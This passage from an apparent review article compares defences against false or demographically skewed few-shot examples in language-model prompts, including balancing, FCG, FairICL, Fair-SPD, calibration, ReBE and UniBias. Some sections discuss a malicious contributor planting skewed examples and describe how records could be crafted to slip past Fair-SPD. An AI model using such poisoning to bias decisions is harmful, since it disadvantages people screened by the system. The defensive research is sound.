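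By other measures, reasoning can reduce bias. Apsel and Jones's *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning lowered scores for implicit bias, meaning biased associations between words, in some classes of models. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) found that models wrote biased code less often when they reasoned first. These findings are compatible with those of Blandfort and colleagues, because a model can have less bias of its own and still follow a biased pattern in its prompt more closely. To test both effects at once, a researcher could put balanced and skewed examples before the paired descriptions that Pan and colleagues used, and run each prompt with and without reasoning.

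## Trials of defences that choose or rewrite the examples

A user who can't retrain a model can still choose and edit the examples in its prompt. Researchers have tested this as a defence against disparities between demographic groups, using methods that range from balancing men and women in the examples to searching thousands of past records for the best set. None of these methods changes the weights of the model that gives the answers.

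### Balancing or swapping the groups

Balancing, as in the income experiments, gives each group the same number of examples and the same mix of labels. Swapping takes a few real examples and adds a copy of each, called a counterfactual example, with the group changed and the label kept. If Mark Dawson was rejected, the copy shows Mary Dawson, also rejected. Gender then can't predict the answer, and no other detail differs between the men and the women. Both methods need only a small set of labelled examples that state each person's group.

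Guo and colleagues tested both defences on their emotion task, using the 6.7-billion-weight OPT model. The table compares them with random examples and with a determinantal point process, which picks relevant and varied examples without considering gender. Gaps between women and men are in percentage points.

| Examples | Accuracy | Gap in overall accuracy, worst seed | Largest recall gap, worst seed | Largest recall gap, mean |
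|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 12.9 | 46.8 | 18 |
| Balanced | 80% | 13.2 | 33.3 | 17 |
| Swapped | 77% | 12.5 | 36.9 | 15 |
| Determinantal point process | 87% | 11.0 | 27.3 | 14 |

Both remedies changed the worst gap in overall accuracy by less than half a point. They cut the worst recall gap by 10 to 14 points, but the mean recall gap fell by only one to three points, which is small compared with its standard deviation of 7 to 9 points across seeds. The method that ignored gender did better than both on every measure. For this model at least, picking relevant and varied examples would have helped more than balancing them.

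Bhaila, Van and colleagues (2024), in *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables*, tested balancing and swapping on the Adult income data, with two Llama 2 models and four examples per prompt. For the model with 13 billion weights, the parity gap between women and men was 14 points with random examples and 13 with either remedy, but swapping widened the recall gap from 11 to 17 points and lowered accuracy from 76% to 68%. For the model with 7 billion weights, balancing halved both gaps from 8 points to 4. Its accuracy also fell from 70% to 63%, on a test where guessing would score 50%, so the gaps may have narrowed partly because the model's predictions got worse.

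Swapping may have reduced accuracy so much because a prompt with four examples then contains only two different people. In the source data, 69% of the men and 89% of the women had low incomes. If the researchers drew the two originals at random from one sex, about 47% of the prompts based on men and 79% of those based on women would have shown only low incomes. Swapping would then have removed the link between group and label but left the label frequencies badly skewed.

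Bhaila and colleagues also tried deleting each person's sex from the balanced examples and making the pronouns neutral. The larger model's parity gap was then 14 points, the same as with random examples.

### Flipping the labels

In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo 50 random records as examples, with the labels reversed so that high earners appeared as low earners and vice versa. On the Adult data, the recall gap between women and men was 48.3 points without examples and 3.7 points with the reversed ones.

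This is a poor remedy, because predictive performance also fell sharply. Liu and colleagues used the test mainly to find out where the bias came from, and they also reported two less damaging ways to narrow the gap. Removing sex from the records, in a prompt without examples, reduced the gap to 27.3 points. Fine-tuning the model on correct labels, which changes its weights, reduced it to 7.1 points.

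Li and colleagues repeat the income test on newer models and include a milder version, which flips only selected labels to weaken the link between group and outcome. This version still puts false answers in the prompt, and those can do more harm than the disparity they are meant to fix.

### A search for representative examples

Hu and colleagues developed a method called FCG, short for Fairness via Clustering-Genetic, to find good examples without testing every possible set. On the Adult data it works as follows:

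1. Divide the labelled records into four subgroups: women with high incomes, women with low incomes, and the same for men.
2. Sort each subgroup into eight clusters of similar people, and keep the five records nearest the centre of each cluster. This leaves 40 candidates per subgroup.
3. Draw a set of examples from one subgroup and test the model with it on a separate set of labelled records. Score the set, and use that score to update the average score of each record in it. Do this ten times, giving records with high averages a better chance of selection each time.
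4. Rank the candidates by average score, and fill the prompt with the best ones in the desired mix of sexes and incomes.

The score gives equal weight to performance and fairness:

```
score = 0.5 × gain in F1 + 0.5 × gain in equalized odds ratio
```

Each gain is the improvement over a prompt without examples, and any gain below 0.05 is counted as 0.05. The equalized odds ratio is the women's recall divided by the men's, or the women's false-positive rate divided by the men's, whichever is smaller.

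With eight balanced examples, FCG produced a parity gap of 14.1 points, compared with an average of 16.9 for random balanced examples. When all eight examples were women, FCG reduced the gap from 15.8 points to 6.6 and raised accuracy from 73% to 78%. However, the model also became more likely to classify people as high earners overall. The share of low earners it misclassified this way rose from about 18% to 31%, as calculated from the published precision and recall.

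Hu and colleagues report a single FCG result for each mix but average the results for random examples over five draws, so luck could explain part of the gain. The scores are also rough, because with sets of eight, a candidate takes part in only two trials on average, and about one in ten would miss all ten trials even if every record had the same chance of being drawn. All the examples in a trial set also come from one subgroup and so share a label, while the final prompt usually mixes labels. A record that works well beside seven other high-earning women may not work as well beside low-earning ones.

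To see which steps mattered, Hu and colleagues chose four of the eight women by score and the other four at random. The parity gap rose to about 12 points, still below the 15.2 points with a fully random set. They infer that clustering helps even without the scores, but half of the examples still came from the top of the ranking, so the scores alone could have produced the improvement.

FCG needs a pool of records with labels and demographic data, and a second labelled set for running the trials. It also needs explicit features, such as age and working hours, to form clusters, so Guo and colleagues ruled it out for their emotion sentences. Embeddings might serve as features for text, since ordinary diversity selection already uses them to cluster texts, but Hu and colleagues tested FCG only on tabular records.

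### Even predictions for an empty question

Fairness-guided prompting needs no second labelled set. Ma and colleagues choose examples by their test with an empty input, which scores how evenly the model spreads its probability p over the labels:

```
evenness = - sum over labels of p × ln(p)
```

With two labels, an even split scores 0.69 and a split of 90% to 10% scores 0.33. The faster of the two search methods scores each example separately and keeps the best few. The other starts with an empty prompt, tries each remaining example at the front, and keeps the one that raises the score most, repeating this until no addition raises it. For eight candidates it needs at most 36 tests, far fewer than the 109,600 possible ordered sets. The user needs the model's label probabilities, which some commercial services don't reveal.

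In the main trial, the second method chose from four examples, and Ma and colleagues compared its accuracy with the average over all possible prompts. On a task with six types of question, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.8% for BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, and from 63.6% to 74.0% for a LLaMA model with 65 billion. On film reviews, accuracy fell by one or two points for both models. Accuracy fell most, from 60.4% to 36.4%, when a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights judged whether sentences were grammatically acceptable, so an even spread on an empty input evidently doesn't guarantee good answers to real ones.

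A perfect score also does not guarantee equal treatment of groups. The screening prompt in which all four men get a Yes and all four women a No could get one, because the empty applicant used for scoring has no gender. Ma and colleagues say that their approach could extend to social bias, but their experiments test only for bias towards particular labels. One possible extension would use two applicants described only as a man and a woman, and favour prompts that give both the same chance of a Yes.

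### Different examples for women and men

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues control the rates for each group directly in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*. For each person in the test, their method finds the most similar people of the same sex in a pool of records. It labels them with the model's own guesses, made without examples in the prompt, so the pool needs no true labels. The user then sets the share of favourable labels separately for women and men. The researchers tried six shares for each group, which gave 36 combinations.

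The trial covered three models and four datasets. On the Adult data, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had a parity ratio of 0.36 without examples and 0.93 with the chosen ones, while its accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. Raising the share of women far enough made the model select women more often than men, so the method lets the user control the selection rates.

The parity scores are high partly because of how the researchers chose which results to report. They measured parity on the test set itself and reported only combinations with a ratio of at least 0.9, using 50 labelled people to pick the most accurate of these. An employer with a complete batch of applicants could do the same, because measuring parity requires no true labels, but one who screens applicants as they arrive would have to fix the shares in advance. The trial doesn't show how well those shares would work for new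 people.

Parity can also improve while error rates become less equal. In predictions of income for New York residents in a US survey, the Mistral model's parity ratio rose from 0.86 to 0.99, but its equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. In predictions of German credit risk, the larger Mixtral model's parity ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.97, but its predictions remained poor, with an accuracy of 47% before and 46% after. The method also treats the sexes differently by design, since a woman and a man with otherwise identical records would get different examples.

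### Learning what a fair example looks like

FairICL, a method by Bhaila and colleagues, uses a small model to select examples for a larger one. They first create artificial records in which sex is unrelated to income, while education, occupation and other details keep their usual links to income. They mix these with real records and add ten new tokens to the small model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent those tokens, so that they help the model predict incomes. The method then ranks the real records by how likely the small model is to produce the new tokens after each one. Each prompt for the larger model includes four examples drawn from the top 100.

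The idea comes from the Bayesian account of in-context learning. The tokens represent the hidden concept that the model must infer, and the best examples are those that indicate it most strongly. Training on artificial records should prevent that concept from including a link between sex and income.

With the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, FairICL reduced the parity gap from 14 points to 8 and the recall gap from 11 to 3, and accuracy hardly changed. Without the artificial records, the same method left a parity gap of 16 points, so the records seem essential. They also have to be realistic. When Bhaila and colleagues drew every detail of the records at random in a test on the smaller model, accuracy dropped to 59%.

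FairICL clearly beat plain balancing in this trial, but it needs a labelled pool (30,000 records here) and a helper model that the user can train. The trial covered one dataset, one attribute and two models from the same family. Comparing the top 100 records with the rest of the pool would show whether those 100 carry a subtler signal or simply include more high-earning women.

For medical images, Li and colleagues followed their glaucoma experiments with a simpler method, FADS, which forms clusters that take demographics into account and then picks similar cases from them. They conclude that balancing the examples this way directly reduces bias. The tables in that study conflict, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

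### Removing planted examples

Recasens and colleagues also tested four defences against their malicious contributor, who had planted 30% of the 80 examples. They assumed the user had no other data, so all four defences delete examples.

The main method, Fair-SPD, calculates the statistical parity difference within the examples and repeatedly deletes the example whose removal brings it closest to zero, stopping when the difference is 0.02 or less. Group balancing equalises the number of examples from each group, and random deletion serves as a control. Both keep as many examples as Fair-SPD does. Correlation filtering removes the examples whose details are most strongly correlated with the protected group, for instance the top 10%.

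The table shows the average size of the parity gap across the four models, in percentage points, for both the artificial records and the predictions of a classifier trained on them.

| Defence | Compas, records | Compas, classifier | Adult, records | Adult, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 32.3 | 31.3 | 15.0 |
| Random deletion | 41.5 | 24.5 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Group balancing | 33.3 | 26.3 | 19.5 | 12.0 |
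| Correlation filtering | 40.3 | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Fair-SPD | 34.0 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 8.0 |

Fair-SPD did best for the classifiers, but large gaps remained on Compas. Random deletion achieved about two thirds of Fair-SPD's improvement there, even though it widened the gap in the records themselves. This suggests that the classifier's gap varies a lot from one set of records to another. Fair-SPD's benefit on Adult is more convincing, because random deletion barely changed the classifier's gap there.

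Removing one skew can leave or create another. In the Adult test with Qwen-70B, Fair-SPD cut the classifier's parity gap from 12 points to 1 but widened its recall gap from 9 points to 36. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, Fair-SPD widened the recall gap in four, narrowed it in three and left it unchanged in one. Recasens and colleagues also found that the classifier's parity gap could still grow as the share of planted examples rose. They suspect that a simple parity check misses more complex links in the planted records.

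Fair-SPD can also unbalance the number of examples from each group. Suppose that 8 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women in the examples have the favourable label. Fair-SPD would delete the records of five women with the unfavourable label, one at a time, until 80% of each group had the favourable one. The prompt would then show twice as many men as women. The rule also cannot distinguish planted records from genuine ones, so all five deleted records might be genuine.

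### Conditions the trials leave out

The next table shows the models and tasks in these trials, and whether the researchers planted examples to skew the results.

| Method | Model families | Task | Planted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping groups | OPT, Llama | Emotions, incomes | No |
| Flipping all labels | GPT | Incomes, credit, reoffending | No |
| FCG | GPT | Incomes | No |
| Fairness-guided prompting | BLOOM, LLaMA, GPT | Text classification | No |
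| Separate rates for women and men | Llama, Mistral | Incomes, credit, health coverage | No |
| FairICL | Llama | Incomes | No |
| Fair-SPD | Granite, Mistral, Qwen | Artificial records | Yes |

Balancing has been tested most widely, including on GPT-5 and other recent models, where it tended to narrow recall gaps but not parity gaps. None of these trials used open-ended text, such as job references; the artificial records come closest, but they have fixed fields. A user could balance the people in example references, but methods that adjust label rates would first need a label, such as whether a reference is warm or cool.

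The planted examples were also easier to defend against than those a determined attacker would use. Recasens and colleagues made them ordinary enough to pass a check for outliers, but did not tailor them to each defence. Someone who knew that a user was running Fair-SPD on gender alone could plant records that favour Black women and White men equally. The rates for women and men would still match, so Fair-SPD would delete nothing.

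None of these trials tested a filter for factually false examples. FCG might remove some by accident, because a false answer that lowers accuracy also lowers an example's score. Fair-SPD would not detect a false chemical symbol. A direct filter could ask the model each example question under a neutral prompt and drop the examples whose answers differ from the model's. If 10 of 100 examples are false and the model answers 80% of such questions correctly, the filter would catch nearly all 10 but also discard about 18 of the 90 true ones, mostly on facts that the model hasn't learned.

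## Trials of defences that leave the examples in place

An employer may not know which of the past decisions in a prompt are wrong or skewed, or may have no others to use. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit the harm without changing the examples. Some methods add an instruction or correct the model's output probabilities, and others change how the model processes the prompt.

### Telling the model to be factual

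The simplest remedy is to add a sentence at the top of the prompt. Simhi and colleagues told models to give entirely factual and precise answers "regardless of any issues in the text". For each model and dataset, they took 500 questions that the model had answered wrongly after three false examples, despite knowing the facts, and asked them again with the instruction added. They did the same for 500 errors on facts the model did not know, then repeated the test with a reworded instruction. The table shows the share of errors that became correct answers.

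| Model and dataset | Known facts | Known facts, reworded instruction | Unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 9.0% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 14.6% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 16.6% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 21.0% | 18.4% | 1.2% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 49.2% | 18.2% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 51.0% | 16.4% | 2.8% |

The instruction contains no facts about the questions, so it can only help a model recall what it already knows. For Mistral, replacing a few of its words with synonyms, such as "irrespective" for "regardless", removed about two thirds of the benefit, although Simhi and colleagues write that the exact phrasing is not crucial. With 500 questions, the margin of error is only about four points.

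The instruction would leave most of the added errors. False examples raised Gemma's error rate on known TriviaQA questions to 15.9%, compared with 4.0% under the truthful prompt, and the instruction would lower it only to about 14.5%. Even Mistral would still get about 9% wrong, nearly twice its error rate under the truthful prompt.

These estimates assume that the instruction does not make the models get wrong any questions they were answering correctly. The trial did not test this, because it only repeated questions that the models had got wrong. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the instruction corrected errors on 1.4% of all known questions. Losing 1.7% of the questions that Gemma was still answering correctly would cancel that gain. Some losses are likely, since almost any change in a prompt's wording alters some answers.

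Some of the repairs may also come from the change in wording rather than from what the instruction means. The same instruction repaired 17–34% of the errors that the models made under the truthful prompt, which had already asked for accurate answers. Repeating a request should not add much, so an irrelevant sentence might have repaired many of these errors too. Testing such a sentence would show how much of the benefit comes from asking for the truth.

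The Bayesian account suggests that the instruction helps only partly because the three false answers remain in the prompt as evidence of an inaccurate speaker. The instruction makes an accurate speaker more likely, but it doesn't identify those answers as false. Current chat models may respond better than these base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. When Jeripity Venkata warned GPT-5.5 that a document might contain errors, the model repeated the document's false claim only 6% of the time. But that warning, unlike the instruction about examples, identified which part of the prompt to distrust.

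Instructions have also done poorly against social bias. Sivakumar and colleagues tried placing fairness instructions before the prompt and asking the model to reflect on its own answer. No strategy consistently broke the link between a model's original bias and its bias under prompting for all the demographic attributes they tested. They targeted bias from training, so an instruction might still do better against a skew in the examples.

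### Calibrating the output probabilities

Calibration leaves the prompt as it is and corrects the model's preference for particular labels. Zhao and colleagues estimate that preference by putting an empty input such as "N/A" in place of the test question. After one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, although it should have favoured neither label. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

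```
q = softmax(W × p + b),   with W = diag(1/p0) and b = 0

p  = label probabilities for the test question, scaled to add up to 1
p0 = label probabilities for the empty input
```

The softmax turns the results back into probabilities without changing their order, so the model's answer is the label with the largest p/p0. Suppose that the model gives a new review a 58% probability of being positive:

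| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input, p0 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| New review, p | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| p/p0 | 0.94 | 1.10 |

Calibration changes the answer from positive to negative. With two labels, it amounts to moving the cut-off for a positive answer from 0.5 to 0.618. The method needs no labelled data and only a few lines of code. In their main trials, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs.

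With four examples, calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0% to 85.9% on news topics and from 60.2% to 69.7% on question types. On film reviews, where the model already scored 93.6%, calibration added less than a point. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to Llama 2 and found smaller gains. Average accuracy over 12 datasets rose by 1.4 points for the 7-billion-weight model and by 0.5 points for the 13-billion-weight model, and calibration lowered the larger model's accuracy on half of the datasets. The Llama 2 prompts had one example per label, so there was no majority label to correct for.

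The empty input can also introduce a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task where a model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model tends to label one as following from the other. Calibration then corrects for a bias that the model does not have on real inputs. A screening prompt that compares a job advert with an applicant's record could have the same problem.

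### Errors that calibration cannot reach

Calibration did almost nothing for factual recall once the prompt contained examples. With four true examples, the largest GPT-3 model completed 62.0% of facts correctly before calibration and 61.8% after. For such open answers, calibration corrects the probability of every possible first token, so it can stop a model from overusing a common word such as "America". But the errors that follow false examples differ from question to question. Gemma named Mary instead of Bathsheba as the mother of Solomon, and Llama named Kennedy instead of Kohl as the German chancellor. Making "Mary" less likely in every answer would not fix the second error, and would do harm where "Mary" is correct.

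Calibration did not eliminate the accuracy loss from false labels in classification. Halawi and colleagues calibrated all their accuracy figures, using each label's median probability over the dataset as the cut-off, but GPT-J still scored 28 points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones. Swapped labels push each review towards the opposite label, so there may be no overall preference for one label that calibration could remove.

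Group majority-label bias, which Xu and colleagues found in medical diagnoses, has the same structure, with the direction of the push depending on the person's group. Suppose that all four men in the screening prompt get a Yes and all four women a No, and that the model then gives four new applicants these invented probabilities:

| Applicant | Probability of Yes | Answer with cut-off 0.50 | Answer with cut-off 0.35 |
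|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified man | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Unqualified man | 0.45 | No | Yes |
| Qualified woman | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| Unqualified woman | 0.20 | No | No |

An empty applicant has no gender, so the model might give it a probability of 0.50. Calibration then changes nothing, and the qualified woman fails. If the empty applicant scores 0.35, she passes, but so does the unqualified man. No single cut-off classifies all four applicants correctly, because the model scores the qualified woman below the unqualified man and calibration applies the same correction to both.

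Separate cut-offs would work here, for instance 0.55 for men and 0.30 for women. The employer could estimate them from two applications left blank except for gender, one for a man and one for a woman. However, the employer would then have to know each applicant's gender and hold men and women to different cut-offs. Zhao and colleagues tested only a correction that is the same for every input.

### Training a reminder

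Guo and colleagues designed ReBE, short for Remind with Bias-aware Embedding, to weaken the link between group and label. A language model turns each token of a prompt into an embedding. ReBE adds a few virtual tokens, which don't stand for real words, to the start of the prompt and trains only their embeddings. For example, with ten virtual tokens and 4,096 numbers in each embedding, training would adjust 40,960 numbers and leave the model's billions of weights unchanged.

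The training minimises a loss, a score that is lower when the model does better, with two parts:

```
total loss = α × accuracy loss + (1 − α) × bias loss
```

The accuracy loss falls as the model gives the correct emotion a higher probability. The bias loss depends on how similar the model's internal representations of different sentences are. For a sad sentence about a man, it falls as the representation moves closer to those of sad sentences about women and away from those of angry, fearful or joyful sentences about men. With just one sentence of each kind, it reduces to:

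```
bias loss = (similarity to a joyful sentence about a man
             − similarity to a sad sentence about a woman) / τ
```

The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Sentences with the same emotion should end up close together whatever the person's gender, so the model should be less likely to use gender when it chooses a label.

The table shows the results for the OPT model with 6.7 billion weights, which had the largest recall gap between women and men when given random examples. The misclassification gap is the largest difference between women and men in how often the model gives a particular wrong label, such as fear for a sad sentence. Gaps are in percentage points.

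| Examples | Accuracy | Recall gap, worst seed | Recall gap, mean | Misclassification gap, worst seed | Misclassification gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 46.8 | 18 | 46.5 | 20 |
| Random, with ReBE | 78% | 32.2 | 15 | 44.7 | 19 |
| Determinantal point process | 87% | 27.3 | 14 | 27.3 | 14 |
| Determinantal point process, with ReBE | 87% | 25.0 | 12 | 24.7 | 12 |

With random examples, ReBE cut the worst recall gap by nearly 15 points but hardly changed the worst misclassification gap. Choosing relevant and varied examples, without any training, did better than random examples with ReBE on every measure in the table except the gap in overall accuracy, which was 8.6 points for the worst seed with ReBE and 11.0 without it. Adding ReBE to the relevant and varied examples lowered the gaps in the table by two or three more points, which is small compared with the variation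 between seeds.

Guo and colleagues tested ReBE on two models for each of four ways of picking examples, and the worst recall gap fell in all eight cases, by 2 to 15 points. This consistency is encouraging, but they chose the models with the largest gaps in overall accuracy, and some of those gaps might have shrunk in a new run even without ReBE.

A further test on GPT-J makes it less clear that the bias loss deserves the credit.

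| Training of the virtual tokens | Accuracy | Recall gap, worst seed | Recall gap, mean | Misclassification gap, worst seed | Misclassification gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 29.5 | 15 | 26.4 | 17 |
| Accuracy loss only | 86% | 29.2 | 13 | 25.0 | 14 |
| Bias loss only | 26% | 19.6 | 2 | 32.7 | 3 |
| Both (ReBE) | 84% | 22.1 | 14 | 28.4 | 18 |

When trained with the bias loss alone, the model was almost guessing among four emotions, so the average gaps nearly disappeared. Guo and colleagues conclude that the bias loss caused the reduction in bias. The worst recall gap supports this, since it fell by 7 to 10 points when training included the bias loss and by only 0.3 points with the accuracy loss alone. But both average gaps were slightly smaller with the accuracy loss alone than with ReBE, and the worst misclassification gap was larger with ReBE than without training.

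ReBE requires access to the model's weights, because training traces errors back through the whole network. It also needs labelled data for the task. Guo and colleagues used 400 training sentences, each labelled with its emotion and the person's group, and another 200 for development. An employer with 400 labelled applications could first try choosing better examples from them, which costs less and, on this evidence, may help more. ReBE might also teach a model to ignore false examples if the training prompts contained some, but the researchers drew their examples from correctly labelled sentences.

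### Switching off biased components

UniBias, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed, removes a preference for certain labels inside the model. It searches the attention heads and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A component counts as biased if it meets three conditions:

- It has a strong effect on the scores of the possible labels.
- It favours some labels over others.
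- Its effect hardly changes from one test input to another.

One head in a Llama 2 model, for instance, attended mostly to the last example, whatever its label or the correct answer. Another head in the same layer usually attended more to the example whose label matched the correct answer, and following that head alone would have classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly. UniBias would switch off only heads like the first. To set its thresholds, it tries many combinations on 20 labelled inputs per class and keeps the one that makes the average label scores most even. It can instead use about twice as many unlabelled inputs.

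Over the 12 datasets, average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.5% for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and from 72.5% to 75.5% for the one with 13 billion. Results also depended less on the choice of examples. When the smaller model classified questions by type, the standard deviation across five draws of examples fell from 12.4 points to 3.2. Switching off one shared set of heads, which the method had often flagged as biased, achieved over three quarters of the average gain on six of the datasets. A developer might therefore be able to edit a model once for many tasks.

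The third condition limits UniBias much as it limits calibration. The effect of a head that favours a Yes for men and a No for women varies with the applicant, so UniBias would tend to leave that head unchanged. It would also tend to leave false induction heads unchanged, because the label they promote depends on the class of the input. Zhou and colleagues did not test false labels or demographic groups.

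Halawi and colleagues switched off five false induction heads in GPT-J. On their toy dataset, these heads had raised the score of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, on a logarithmic scale, while random sets of five heads had almost no such effect. With the five heads off, more than 60% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples remained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that setting a head's output to zero can itself cause errors, by putting the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that substituting the head's average output might work better.

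More recent methods are more selective. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* masked attention heads that attend strongly to one position among the examples and whose output changes a lot when the example there is corrupted. Masking them had a substantial effect on the answers, which supports the idea that these heads help a single bad example mislead the model.

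*When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a way to avoid artificially setting neurons to zero. The researchers run each question with and without examples and look for neurons that favour the answer implied by the examples over the true one. On new questions, they give those neurons the values they had in the run without examples. The model produces these values normally, but restoring them could also remove something useful that the neurons had picked up from correct examples. The paper acknowledges that the comparison may reflect the length or format of the examples rather than their content.

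In *HACK*, steering a model's internal state corrected some errors on known facts. Those errors followed true examples, so the result doesn't show how well steering works after false ones. *HACK* also found that some existing remedies did well on average but failed disproportionately on high-confidence errors. *FairSteer* (2025) applies steering to social bias. Its tests include a comparison with other remedies on BBQ, the benchmark of stereotyped scenes. One of those remedies used counterfactual few-shot examples.

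### Access to hosted models

None of these trials tested a single method against both false answers in the examples and group disparity. The table shows what researchers tested for each main method and what access a user needs to apply it.

| Method | False answers in the examples | Group disparity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be factual | Tested | Not tested | Prompt |
| Calibration | Tested with false labels | Not tested | Output probabilities |
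| ReBE | Not tested | Tested | Weights and labelled data |
| UniBias | Not tested | Not tested | Weights |
| Switching off false induction heads | Tested with false labels | Not tested | Weights |

Companies such as OpenAI offer their leading models through an interface that does not expose the weights or internal states. Users can therefore apply the last three methods only to open models, but they can use an instruction with any model.

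Calibration requires a service that returns probabilities, and OpenAI has restricted access to them. In 2026, a user in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quoted an error message for the GPT-5 series that said reasoning models do not support them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user could get probabilities for classification labels with reasoning switched off, but not when the model also had to reply in a fixed data format. Calibration was therefore unavailable with reasoning switched on, and in the audits by Blandfort and colleagues, reasoning made models follow skewed examples much more closely.

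A user could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With 100 repeats, an estimate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is nearly as large as GPT-3's 12-point lean on "N/A". The employer would also have to repeat the question for every applicant as well as the empty one.
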